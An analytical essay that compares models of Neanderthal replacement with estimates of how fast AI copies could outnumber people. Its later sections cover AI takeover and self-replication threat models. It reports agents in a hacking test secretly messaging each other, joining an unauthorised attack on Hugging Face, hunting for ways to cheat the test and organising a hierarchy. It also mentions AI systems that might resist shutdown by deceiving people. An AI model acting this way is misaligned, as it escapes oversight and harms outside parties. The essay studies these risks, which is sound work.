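The argument is strongest against the model in which a small, lasting fall in births among young women drives the Neanderthals extinct. A fall in births is already a fall in fitness, and bad luck could hardly keep births low for 10,000 years. Currie and Meneganzin note that Degioanni and colleagues chose young mothers because, in large mammals, the birth rate of young females is one of the first to change when the environment changes. The fall still needs a cause, whether hunger, climate or competition.

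Migration is less clear-cut. Currie and Meneganzin argue that modern humans win in Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model because Africa has room for more bands, which is a fact about the environment. This is true when bands migrate in both directions, but when they migrate only from Africa, the size of the African population doesn't matter. The one-way flow then needs an explanation, and Shultz and colleagues see it as a sign of a modern human advantage.

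Similarly, the dilution model doesn't explain why modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals. It assumes an almost unlimited supply of modern humans, which Amadei and colleagues justify with estimates that modern humans were 10 to 100 times as numerous as Neanderthals. Amadei and colleagues also accept that demography can't be fully separated from the environment and from contact between the two populations.

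Currie and Meneganzin suggest two possible reasons for the Neanderthals' small group size. Repeated swings in climate may have kept shrinking their population, or their way of organising groups may have been good enough until they had to compete with modern humans. Small populations do not always die out. Wandering albatrosses, cheetahs and Channel Island foxes all went through population crashes that left them with little genetic diversity, but have lasted in fairly stable numbers for thousands of years.

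Currie and Meneganzin treat the Neanderthals' small groups as background to the extinction. The groups had long been small, so their size can't explain when the Neanderthals died out, but it could still have been a cause if larger groups would have survived the same shock.

They make an exception for bad luck, such as a run of deaths in a small band, which can happen without an environmental or competitive cause. But they warn against treating demography and chance as the same thing. A model can leave out differences in fitness and still depend on them, if those differences produced the group sizes or migration rates it starts with.

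### Can numbers outlast their source?

A population's size can still affect the outcome after the cause of that size has gone. In the two-wave model of Kumata and colleagues, two otherwise identical populations compete, and the one that has already reached the higher density eliminates the other. Swapping their numbers at the moment of contact would reverse the outcome without changing the climate, the land or anyone's ability to learn. In this model, numbers are therefore a separable cause by Currie and Meneganzin's own test.

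It also doesn't matter why a group is the size it is. In the earlier example of a valley where modern humans needed at least 62 people to replace 100 Neanderthals, a group of 70 that lost 20 people would fail whether those 20 had drowned in a flood or joined a different band.

Currie and Meneganzin consider a related reply, that small numbers might have doomed the Neanderthals in almost any environment and against almost any competitor. They answer that the numbers would still depend in each case on particular environmental or competitive conditions. But if having a source disqualified numbers as a cause, it would disqualify competition too. In the ecocultural models, modern humans compete better because there are enough of them to keep their skills, so their advantage has a demographic source. The plague example has the same weakness, since a town that sent half its people into the countryside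 would have become less crowded at once, without undoing centuries of growth.

The argument also depends on a broad sense of "environment" that includes the size of Africa. People who blame the climate for the Neanderthals' extinction are not referring to Africa's size, so an explanation based on it can still compete with the ones archaeologists disagree about, such as a colder climate or better tools.

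However, the effects of past accidents usually fade. Suppose a valley with food for 100 people loses half of them. If the population grows by 30% per generation when land is empty, and more slowly as the valley fills, it will recover to 90 in about seven generations, or less than 200 years. After that, its size depends on the land and how people use it, much as Currie and Meneganzin claim. A past accident matters only if modern humans arrive before the recovery, or if the same land has two stable population sizes, as in the ecocultural models. Even then, if modern humans can increase from small numbers and Neanderthals can't, starting numbers affect only the speed of the replacement.

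Even when numbers are decisive, they work through competition. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, the pressure on Neanderthals from modern humans is the number of modern humans multiplied by the competition coefficient. Halving either value halves the pressure, and if either is zero there is no pressure. We therefore can't divide the pressure into a share from numbers and a share from competition.

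Currie and Meneganzin are right that numbers did not act alone, but their argument doesn't rule out numbers as a cause distinct from ability or climate. Showing that numbers were such a cause in Europe would require evidence that modern humans were already more numerous where the two groups met, for reasons unrelated to ability, but the earliest sites suggest small, scattered groups.

### Should chance be the default explanation?

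Kolodny and Feldman call their neutral model a parsimonious alternative that "should a priori be preferred", that is, before considering the evidence. Vaesen and colleagues also offered their small-population models as a possible "null hypothesis" against which to test later theories, according to Popular Archaeology's *Inbreeding and population/demographic shifts could have led to Neanderthal extinction*.

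A *null hypothesis* is an assumption, usually that something has no effect, that researchers test by trying to reject it. In a drug trial, one group of patients will often recover slightly faster even if the drug does nothing. Because the researchers assign patients to groups at random, they can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. If the observed difference is no larger than that, they have failed to detect an effect, but they haven't shown that the drug is useless.

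In *Not null enough*, Bausman and Halina call a hypothesis "pseudo-null" when researchers accept it by default merely because it is simple. They argue that this default is unjustified outside the experimental and mathematical setting of a statistical test. Currie and Meneganzin apply the same objection to the neutral model of the Neanderthals' replacement. Chance in a drug trial is noise that could hide the drug's effect, but in the neutral model it is a proposed cause of the replacement, so it needs evidence like any other proposed cause.

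Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. A fair coin gives at least seven heads 17% of the time, so we can't reject fairness at the usual 5% level. But we also can't reject the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a coin with that bias gives exactly seven heads almost twice as often as a fair one. If we had started with the biased coin as our default, we would have kept it.

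The neutral model can pass Kolodny and Feldman's test even if only about one simulation in 20 is as fast as the real replacement. A model that gives modern humans a suitable advantage might be that fast in half its runs, so the evidence could still favour that model. Uncertainty about the number of bands and the rate of turnover makes the neutral model harder to reject without making it more likely to be true.

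Simplicity doesn't settle the choice either. Currie and Meneganzin point out that an explanation based only on competition, or only on climate, also has just one kind of cause. The two proposed defaults are simple in different ways, so counting their assumptions doesn't show which one should be the default. Kolodny and Feldman assume that both populations competed for the same territories. Vaesen and colleagues consider that assumption contested and do without it, but their explanation works only if births fall steeply in small populations.

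Simplicity counts against models that can be adjusted to match almost any date. But the neutral model also has adjustable values, and it requires the two populations to be almost exactly equal in fitness.

The neutral model is more useful as a baseline for what would happen without an advantage, and Kolodny and Feldman say it would serve this purpose even if there were clear evidence of selection. They also offer evidence against a cultural advantage. If better culture had carried modern humans from Africa into Europe, archaeologists might expect to find similar tools all along the route, but they have found no clear sign of this. The full set of Upper Palaeolithic innovations also did not appear in Siberia, East Asia, Australia and New Guinea until 10,000 to 20,000 years later. This evidence supports the neutral explanation better than calling it the default does, but modern humans could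 still have had an advantage in birth spacing or inherited fitness.

### What do specialists think?

In 2020, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt asked specialists to rate from 0 to 6 how much various factors had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. For their study, *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, they emailed 622 researchers who had recently published articles mentioning Neanderthals, and recruited others through Twitter. The email response rate was 29.2%, and 216 people answered at least one question about the causes.

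| Group of factors | Average score | Scores for individual factors |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 3.41 | Population size 4.44, inbreeding 3.12, chance fluctuations 3.03, Allee effects 2.74 |
| Environmental | 3.08 | Climate 3.20, epidemics 2.76 |
| Competitive | 2.40 | Social advantages 3.19, economic 2.63, technological 2.60, cognitive 2.19, physical 1.51 |

Demography leads because of population size. Currie and Meneganzin calculate that without this factor, the demographic score falls to 2.96, below the environmental score of 3.08. But these figures aren't quite comparable. The 2.96 matches a simple average of the three remaining demographic factors. The 3.08 is an average of each respondent's own average, which gives climate extra weight because 30% of respondents answered "don't know" for epidemics. A simple average of the two environmental factors is 2.98, so demography and environment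 are practically tied, with competition still last.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "population size". They may have meant that Neanderthals were always few, that their groups became too small to survive, or only that their numbers fell, which happens in any extinction. The survey therefore can't show how many specialists think modern humans won because they were more numerous.

The low score for competition is partly a result of averaging. A respondent who gave social advantages a 6 and the other four advantages a 0 would have averaged only 1.2 for competition, despite being convinced that it was decisive. The low score may therefore come more from disagreement about which advantage mattered than from doubt that there was one. A year before the survey, Degioanni and colleagues had described competition as the most commonly accepted explanation. The survey was the first of its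 kind, so it can't show whether opinion had changed.

### How the models compare

The times in the table below are not independent evidence for the models, because modellers often chose settings to fit the archaeological dates. Observations that only some of the models can explain are more useful. For example, in four of the regions that Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues studied, Neanderthals may have disappeared before modern humans arrived. If they did, only the small-population models could explain it without an outside cause.

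| Type of model | What it assumes | Does it need a modern human advantage? | Time to replacement or extinction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with a fixed advantage (Flores, Zubrow) | Both groups depend on the same land and food | Yes, in births or deaths | 5,000 years with an edge of 5.8% per generation, or 14,400 years with 2%, starting from one modern human per ten Neanderthals | Long, stable coexistence on the same scarce food |
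| Advancing wave (Currat and Excoffier) | Modern humans grow, move and compete locally | Yes, in carrying capacity | About 8,000 or 12,500 years, depending on the settings | Overlaps of several thousand years within a small area |
| Ecocultural (Gilpin and colleagues, Kumata and colleagues) | Enough skilled people sharply raise the carrying capacity | Not in ability, but they need a head start in skills or numbers | Almost 3,900 years of coexistence at 1,000 km from the start, and over 15,000 at 4,000 km, in Kumata and colleagues' example | Neanderthals disappearing before dense modern human settlement, or skills passing freely between the groups |
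| Neutral drift (Kolodny and Feldman) | Equal bands, with more migration out of Africa than into it | No | 12,000 years or less in one simulation in 20, with 100 bands and a change of occupant every 500 years | Many more independent bands, or territories that rarely changed hands |
| Small-population extinction (Vaesen and colleagues, Degioanni and colleagues) | Births fall because groups are small or conditions worsen | No | Within 10,000 years for Vaesen and colleagues, and about 4,800 to 11,200 on average for Degioanni and colleagues | Large, well-connected Neanderthal groups shortly before the end |
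| Genetic dilution (Amadei and colleagues) | Modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal groups and interbreed | No, but they need a much larger population | 10,000 to 30,000 years | Late Neanderthals with no recent modern human ancestors |

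## How quickly could copies of AI systems outnumber people?

Humans take about 25 years to raise a generation, but an operator can start another copy of a trained AI model as soon as hardware is free to run it. The new copy starts with all the original's skills. The number of copies therefore depends mainly on how much hardware there is and how much of it each copy uses.

### What limits the number of copies?

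Running a model after its training is called *inference*. The largest number of copies that can run together is:

copies = computing power available for inference / computing power per copy

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The computing power a copy needs is the FLOP per token multiplied by the tokens it produces per second.

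*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, provides numbers for this formula. It estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had inference hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. This hardware could perform about 10^25 FLOP per day. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

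If we take 300 billion, the hardware could run about 19 million copies at 20 tokens per second, or just under 4 million at 100 tokens per second. Total output is the same in both cases, so a count of copies means little without their speed.

Cost also limits the number of copies, because an operator has no reason to run one whose work is worth less than its computing bill. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do certain programming tasks for $1 to $10 each, while an engineer would take an hour and cost $50 to $100 per task.

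### Why is a copy not equivalent to a person?

Epoch AI wanted to know how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match. It first estimated from computing power and message counts that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens per day. It then converted these tokens into workdays in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words per minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by this number gives 80 million workers.
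- In tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A workday is then 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, which gave about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its first estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

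The figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. If a model can't do a job, running a million copies of it may not help. Epoch AI noted that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not do with any amount of computing power.

Copies can also work longer hours than people. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects future systems to take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment or software may limit this speed. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for laboratory results, a researcher who thinks 100 times faster would still need just over half the original time.

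### From Karnofsky to Epoch AI

The best-known early version of the argument about numbers is by Holden Karnofsky, who published Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog in 2022. He pointed out that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware to run an enormous number of copies. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second:

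10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training had taken six months, the same machines could run about 600 million copies at once. Karnofsky expected the number to keep growing as the copies earned money to rent more hardware and found ways to use it more efficiently.

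Karnofsky set this scenario in about 2036, with a training run of 10^30 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's 2025 inference hardware would need about 270 years to perform that much computation. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a smaller number of copies at an earlier date. He thinks the hardware used to train a powerful model in about 2027 will be able to run millions of copies of it.

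MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure growth in research effort instead of the number of copies. They combine trends in training, inference and algorithmic efficiency, and estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold per year, while the number of human researchers is growing about 4% per year. They describe AI research effort as growing more than 500 times faster. At these rates, AI research effort doubles in less than three months and the number of human researchers doubles in almost 18 years, so the doubling times differ by a factor of about 80.

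The comparison also counts better computers and methods as growth in AI research effort, but measures human researchers only by headcount, which leaves out the better tools they get every year. Because part of a 25-fold increase in AI research effort comes from better models, the number of copies grows less than 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion does not depend on that rate continuing, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts very rapid progress, such as a century's worth in a decade, once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly.

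The most recent estimate is in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report. Li and Bye start from projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 would be enough for, then multiply by the number of *agents* each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that carries out tasks such as programming.

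Agents running on today's most capable models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent works the hours of 4.2 employees, so this amounts to roughly 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many, which would match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

These numbers describe what the hardware could run, but companies will use some of that hardware to train new models. Delays in building data centres could also leave chips unused.

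Output depends on productivity as well as hours worked. *Counting AGIs* (2024) estimates that 100 million AI systems would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, but only if each were as productive as a typical American worker.

### How many agents are running now?

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any given time in August. If they ran without a break, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees.

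The count of 30,000 agents excludes those on Anthropic's other internal platforms, copies of its model Claude that work for customers, and other companies' models. It is a minimum for one company, and we can't use it to estimate the world total. It also doesn't measure how much useful work each agent did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that none of the AI research and development Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person.

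OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time was less than the human staff's total working time. Because 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, the three-to-one ratio is equivalent to roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

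Agents also take up people's time. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent needs ten minutes of attention for every eight hours of work, one person can supervise at most 48 agents, however much hardware is available.

### From one million copies to eight billion

Suppose one million copies are running today. To match the world's population of about eight billion, their number must grow 8,000-fold, which takes 13 doublings. If the number of copies doubles every six months, this takes about 6.5 years.

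Computing power has grown more slowly than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold per year from 2019 to 2025. If the number of copies grows at that rate, it will take about 9.8 years to reach eight billion. The leading machines are only part of the world's hardware, so total computing power may have grown at a different rate.

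| Copies at the start | Time to eight billion, doubling every six months | Time to eight billion, growing 2.5-fold per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (Anthropic's platform) | 9.0 years | 13.6 years |
| 1 million | 6.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 7 million (Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, in human workers) | 5.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 100 million (within Li and Bye's range) | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |

As with the Neanderthals, a large head start saves less time than we might expect. Starting with 100 million AI copies instead of one million cuts the time needed to outnumber people by only about half.

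The time also depends on what "outnumber" means. If copies work around the clock, 1.9 billion of them would match the hours of eight billion full-time workers. Starting from one million, they would reach that number in about 8.2 years if they grew 2.5-fold each year.

### Chips, power and computation per task

Both growth rates depend on manufacturers continuing to increase the supply of chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

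Power is a further limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and that the largest one needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. At that rate, the largest would need about 270 gigawatts after 9.8 years, more than half of the average electricity use of the United States. Growth is therefore likely to slow before then unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

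The computation each copy needs may also change, rising if models reason for longer or handle harder tasks and falling if software improves. The next table starts with one million copies and assumes total computing power grows 2.5-fold per year.

| Computation per copy | Growth in the number of copies | Time to eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 5-fold per year | 5.6 years |
| Stays the same | 2.5-fold per year | 9.8 years |
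| Rises by 50% every year | 1.7-fold per year | 17.6 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.25-fold per year | 40 years |

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) gives some support for the faster growth. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. If costs kept falling at that rate, an operator spending the same amount each year on copies at a fixed level of performance could go from one million copies to eight billion in about 3.5 years. But operators often use the savings to run a better model instead of more copies of the old one. For example, the median user of agents in OpenAI's research organisation now uses more than $600 of inference per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

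Demand could become the limit instead. Li and Bye calculate that if companies sold a fifth of the projected computing power at current prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion per year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold annually, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So prices might have to fall, or some of the hardware might be underused. Epoch AI found a shortage in May, but chips ordered during a shortage may arrive after it has ended.

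Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* addresses the same uncertainty with two separate estimates of how many AI systems might deserve moral consideration. One is based on chip production and efficiency, and the other on how widely people will adopt such systems for different uses.

### What would a small advantage do with fast copying?

The replacement-time formula from the earlier section on births and deaths gives time in rounds of reproduction, so we can also apply it to competing versions of an AI system. With a starting ratio of ten to one and an advantage of 2% per round, replacement takes 345 rounds. That is about 8,600 years for human generations, but less than a year for AI systems copied daily.

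| Length of a round | Starting from 10 copies per rival copy (345 rounds) | Starting from 1 copy per 10 rival copies (576 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 8,600 years | 14,400 years |
| One month | 29 years | 48 years |
| One week | 6.6 years | 11 years |
| One day | 345 days | 1.6 years |

These times apply to variants that copy themselves and compete for the same hardware, but today companies decide which models to run and how many copies to start. A company can replace every copy of an old model at once, or keep a weaker model because customers depend on it.

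Even if variants did compete in this way, fast copying would not create more hardware. One variant could take over a fixed number of chips within a year without increasing the total number of copies. The calculation also doesn't apply directly to AI and people, because people don't need chips to live or have children.

Chance would still eliminate most new variants. By the standard formula used earlier for bands of modern humans, a variant that starts as a single copy with a 2% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over a large, fixed amount of hardware. If the variant becomes common, chance matters much less.

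As in Zubrow's simulations, the time to replacement also depends on the period over which the advantage is measured. Daily copying leads to replacement within a year only if the variant gains 2% every day. If the variant is slightly cheaper to run and gains 2% more hardware than its rival each year, replacement takes 345 years, even if every copy restarts daily.

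## Would greater numbers let AI systems displace people?

AI copies could outnumber people in about ten years if hardware keeps growing at recent rates. But outnumbering people isn't enough to displace them. Chickens already outnumber us by about three to one. The argument from numbers to displacement therefore needs more premises:

1. AI copies come to outnumber people.
2. They need resources that people also need.
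3. They act together, or at least not on people's behalf.
4. People cannot limit how fast they multiply.
5. People therefore lose control or resources, even if no single copy is more able than a person.

Displacing people could mean reducing their numbers or taking control of their future, and the second could happen without the first. The Neanderthals disappeared as a population, and the models of their replacement predict how many of each group remain alive. Most people who worry about AI are also concerned about who makes decisions, which these models don't cover.

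### Numbers and selection

The five steps combine the work of two people, each of whom makes only part of the argument. In a 2022 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky sets aside AI systems far more intelligent than people and argues that copies of AI systems with roughly human abilities could still defeat humanity because they could "out-number and out-resource" it. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet.

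In the post, Karnofsky assumes the third premise instead of arguing that AI systems would want to do this. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building systems that coordinate against humanity, and considers only whether an attack would succeed. He also suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, rather than those of an average worker.

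In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives a reason to expect the third premise to be true. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options and may make more money, so other companies copy them. After many rounds of copying, the most common agents are those that spread best, whatever their first designers intended.

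Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", meaning that their behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. Its users may be delighted with the result, but they have less control than before.

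Hendrycks bases his argument on numbers and also on his expectation that AI systems will become vastly more capable than people. He compares our possible future to the present position of gorillas and tigers, whose survival depends on us. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite a similar comparison, also based on intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem".

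In online debates, people use the Neanderthals to argue both for and against the danger. Some point out that violence harmed modern humans too, and that no single person controlled them all, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. Others imagine reviving Neanderthals, engineered to be smarter and stronger than us, and doubt that they would try to take over if they grew up in our society. The first argument works only if modern humans caused the disappearance, and there is no archaeological evidence that violence played a part. The second depends on how far the revived Neanderthals would share our laws and interests, so it is about the third premise.

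### Do AI copies and people need the same things?

Populations that depend on different resources can coexist, and AI copies don't need food, while people can live without chips. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) gives the general rule that if populations affect one another only through the resources they consume, no more populations can coexist in the long run than there are resources.

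But both people and AI systems use electricity. Epoch AI's central estimate was that hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100 chips could do the work of 7 million people. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, each digital worker would use 96 watts, almost the same as the power an adult gets from food. Eight billion digital workers would need about 770 gigawatts, or roughly a fifth of the world's electricity.

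Using a fifth of the world's electricity would raise prices but leave most of the supply for people. That estimate is very uncertain. The AI systems would need nearly four times the world's electricity if the same hardware ran only 400,000 workers, the low end of Epoch AI's range, but half of one percent if it ran 300 million, the high end. More efficient chips would also reduce the electricity needed.

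Competition for income could matter sooner. Most people buy their food with wages, so if copies did the same work for less, people could lose access to food that no AI system wants. Today, the money copies earn goes to the people who own or rent them, so much of this competition would be between people who own AI systems and people who don't. Governments could reduce it by using taxes and payments to share the gains, whereas the Neanderthals had no share in the success of modern humans.

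AI systems could also increase the resources people have. The Lotka-Volterra equations would represent this with a negative competition coefficient, meaning that each additional copy of an AI system would raise the number of people the world can support. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether people and AI could become so dependent on each other that they evolve into a single unit, as separate cells once did. Competition would then describe the relationship poorly, and AI systems would be much harder to switch off.

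### Would the copies act together?

Modern humans didn't coordinate their spread across Europe, and none of the models of replacement requires coordination. AI systems could also displace people through competition without coordinating, if each one pursued something other than people's interests. They would need to coordinate only for a takeover of the kind Karnofsky describes.

Copies of one model have advantages in working together. Because they have the same training, they may reach the same conclusions without discussing them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, says in a quote published by Claremont McKenna College that thousands of identical copies can each study different data and share what they learn. Hendrycks adds that people can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI system might maintain thousands or millions.

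But copies also share faults. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies reason in the same way, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the majority's chance of being right stays at 60%. Hendrycks points out that planting several varieties of seed reduces the risk that one disease will destroy the whole field, and he expects AI systems to vary for this reason. Variation makes a population more resilient but weakens the case for expecting its members to agree.

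An incident in July 2026 provides the best evidence so far of unplanned cooperation between AI agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together they achieved things that single agents could not.

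The AI agents also formed a hierarchy. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent handed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the others. None of the population models includes this much organisation.

The agents also shared an error. Within hours they had a method of cheating that, as METR understands it, would have worked. They didn't use it because they wrongly assumed that OpenAI had added a further check to the test, and hundreds of them then spent days trying to get around it. They had taken the idea of this check from a published description of the test, so we can't tell how much of the error came from their similar training and how much from reading and repeating the same thing.

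The 700 agents were 58% of those that ever used the message board, but that share isn't an estimate of how many AI copies would cooperate against people. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task, which gave them an unusual reason to work together, and they were trying to pass a test. The incident does show that separate agents can find one another and pursue a common project that their operator did not intend. The agents came from several models, so cooperation did not require identical copies.

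Companies and governments might use their own AI systems to resist hostile ones. Karnofsky considers this "balance of power" and replies that only the total numbers and resources of AI systems and people matter, if the AI systems have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate. But AI systems with different jobs might not coordinate, and then their total number would not measure the strength of one side. For example, a million copies that work for a bank and a million that protect it from fraud are not a single group of two million.

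### Who decides how fast they multiply?

The largest difference between the two cases is that no one, including the Neanderthals, could set the birth rate of modern humans, whereas people can control how many AI copies run. People build the hardware, supply its power and pay its bills, and a company can stop a copy whenever it chooses.

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks by comparing AI development to animal breeding. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that the breeding of cattle and dogs does too. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and often choose docile ones. Even breeders who compete ruthlessly will produce gentle dogs if buyers want them. Similarly, companies that compete for customers might select obedient and reliable AI systems.

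They also argue that AI development differs from natural selection in other ways. Engineers can make large, deliberate changes, while evolution mostly proceeds by small ones. Engineers can also borrow improvements from unrelated systems, so AI systems don't form clearly separate lineages that compete with one another.

Domestication protects people only if they can see what they are selecting. A farmer soon notices an aggressive bull, but Hendrycks warns that an AI system may spread because it merely appears useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. He also expects systems that are difficult to switch off to last longer than those that are easy to replace. If a hospital can't run without an AI system, its managers may keep it despite their doubts.

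A company may be able to stop its own copies of an AI system, but if it does so alone, it may lose customers to its rivals. People can therefore limit the number of copies, but may not agree to do so.

In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. They conclude that human control over reproduction must be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich, partly because of how quickly AI systems could change. Stuff South Africa reports their argument that a language model, unlike a farm animal, could predict what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find the code to do it. But Boudry and Friederich agree with them on the most important point,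 that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models for some of the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%.

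The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The models were also weakest at the later stages, such as keeping access to a new machine. To copy itself without permission, a system would have to complete every stage while avoiding detection. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also notes that, according to the report, there was not yet evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. These results predate the models of 2026, which may do better.

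It is less clear how well people could stop unauthorised copies. In a later incident, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking exercise. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The July attack also wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. In both cases the agents depended on hardware that someone else controlled. But an operator has to notice a problem before switching anything off, and the July agents had been exchanging messages for days.

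Karnofsky expects a hostile population of AI systems to prepare for a shutdown. It could pay or deceive people into renting servers for it, or make a company's machines appear to be doing their normal work. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, and each would take considerable skill as well as large numbers.

### A separate species or a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with a competing population. They object that both utopian and dystopian accounts treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, though its effects may be very large. On this view, even eight billion copies of an AI system would not be a competing population. They also expect AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences, which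 would give institutions time to adapt.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Other critics add that careless organisations may adopt AI quickly even if hospitals and banks don't.

The Neanderthal models support the first of these replies. Modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals with an advantage too small for anyone at the time to notice, so slow change can still end in replacement. Slow change does give people time to respond, but that time is valuable only if they can influence the outcome, and the Neanderthals, who had thousands of years, had no control over modern human births.

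The July attack doesn't fit either view neatly. Unlike motors, the agents found one another and divided up work that nobody had given them. But they had no independent means of survival, and they stopped when their runs ended. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last we will get. Karnofsky also expects warnings but doubts that they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

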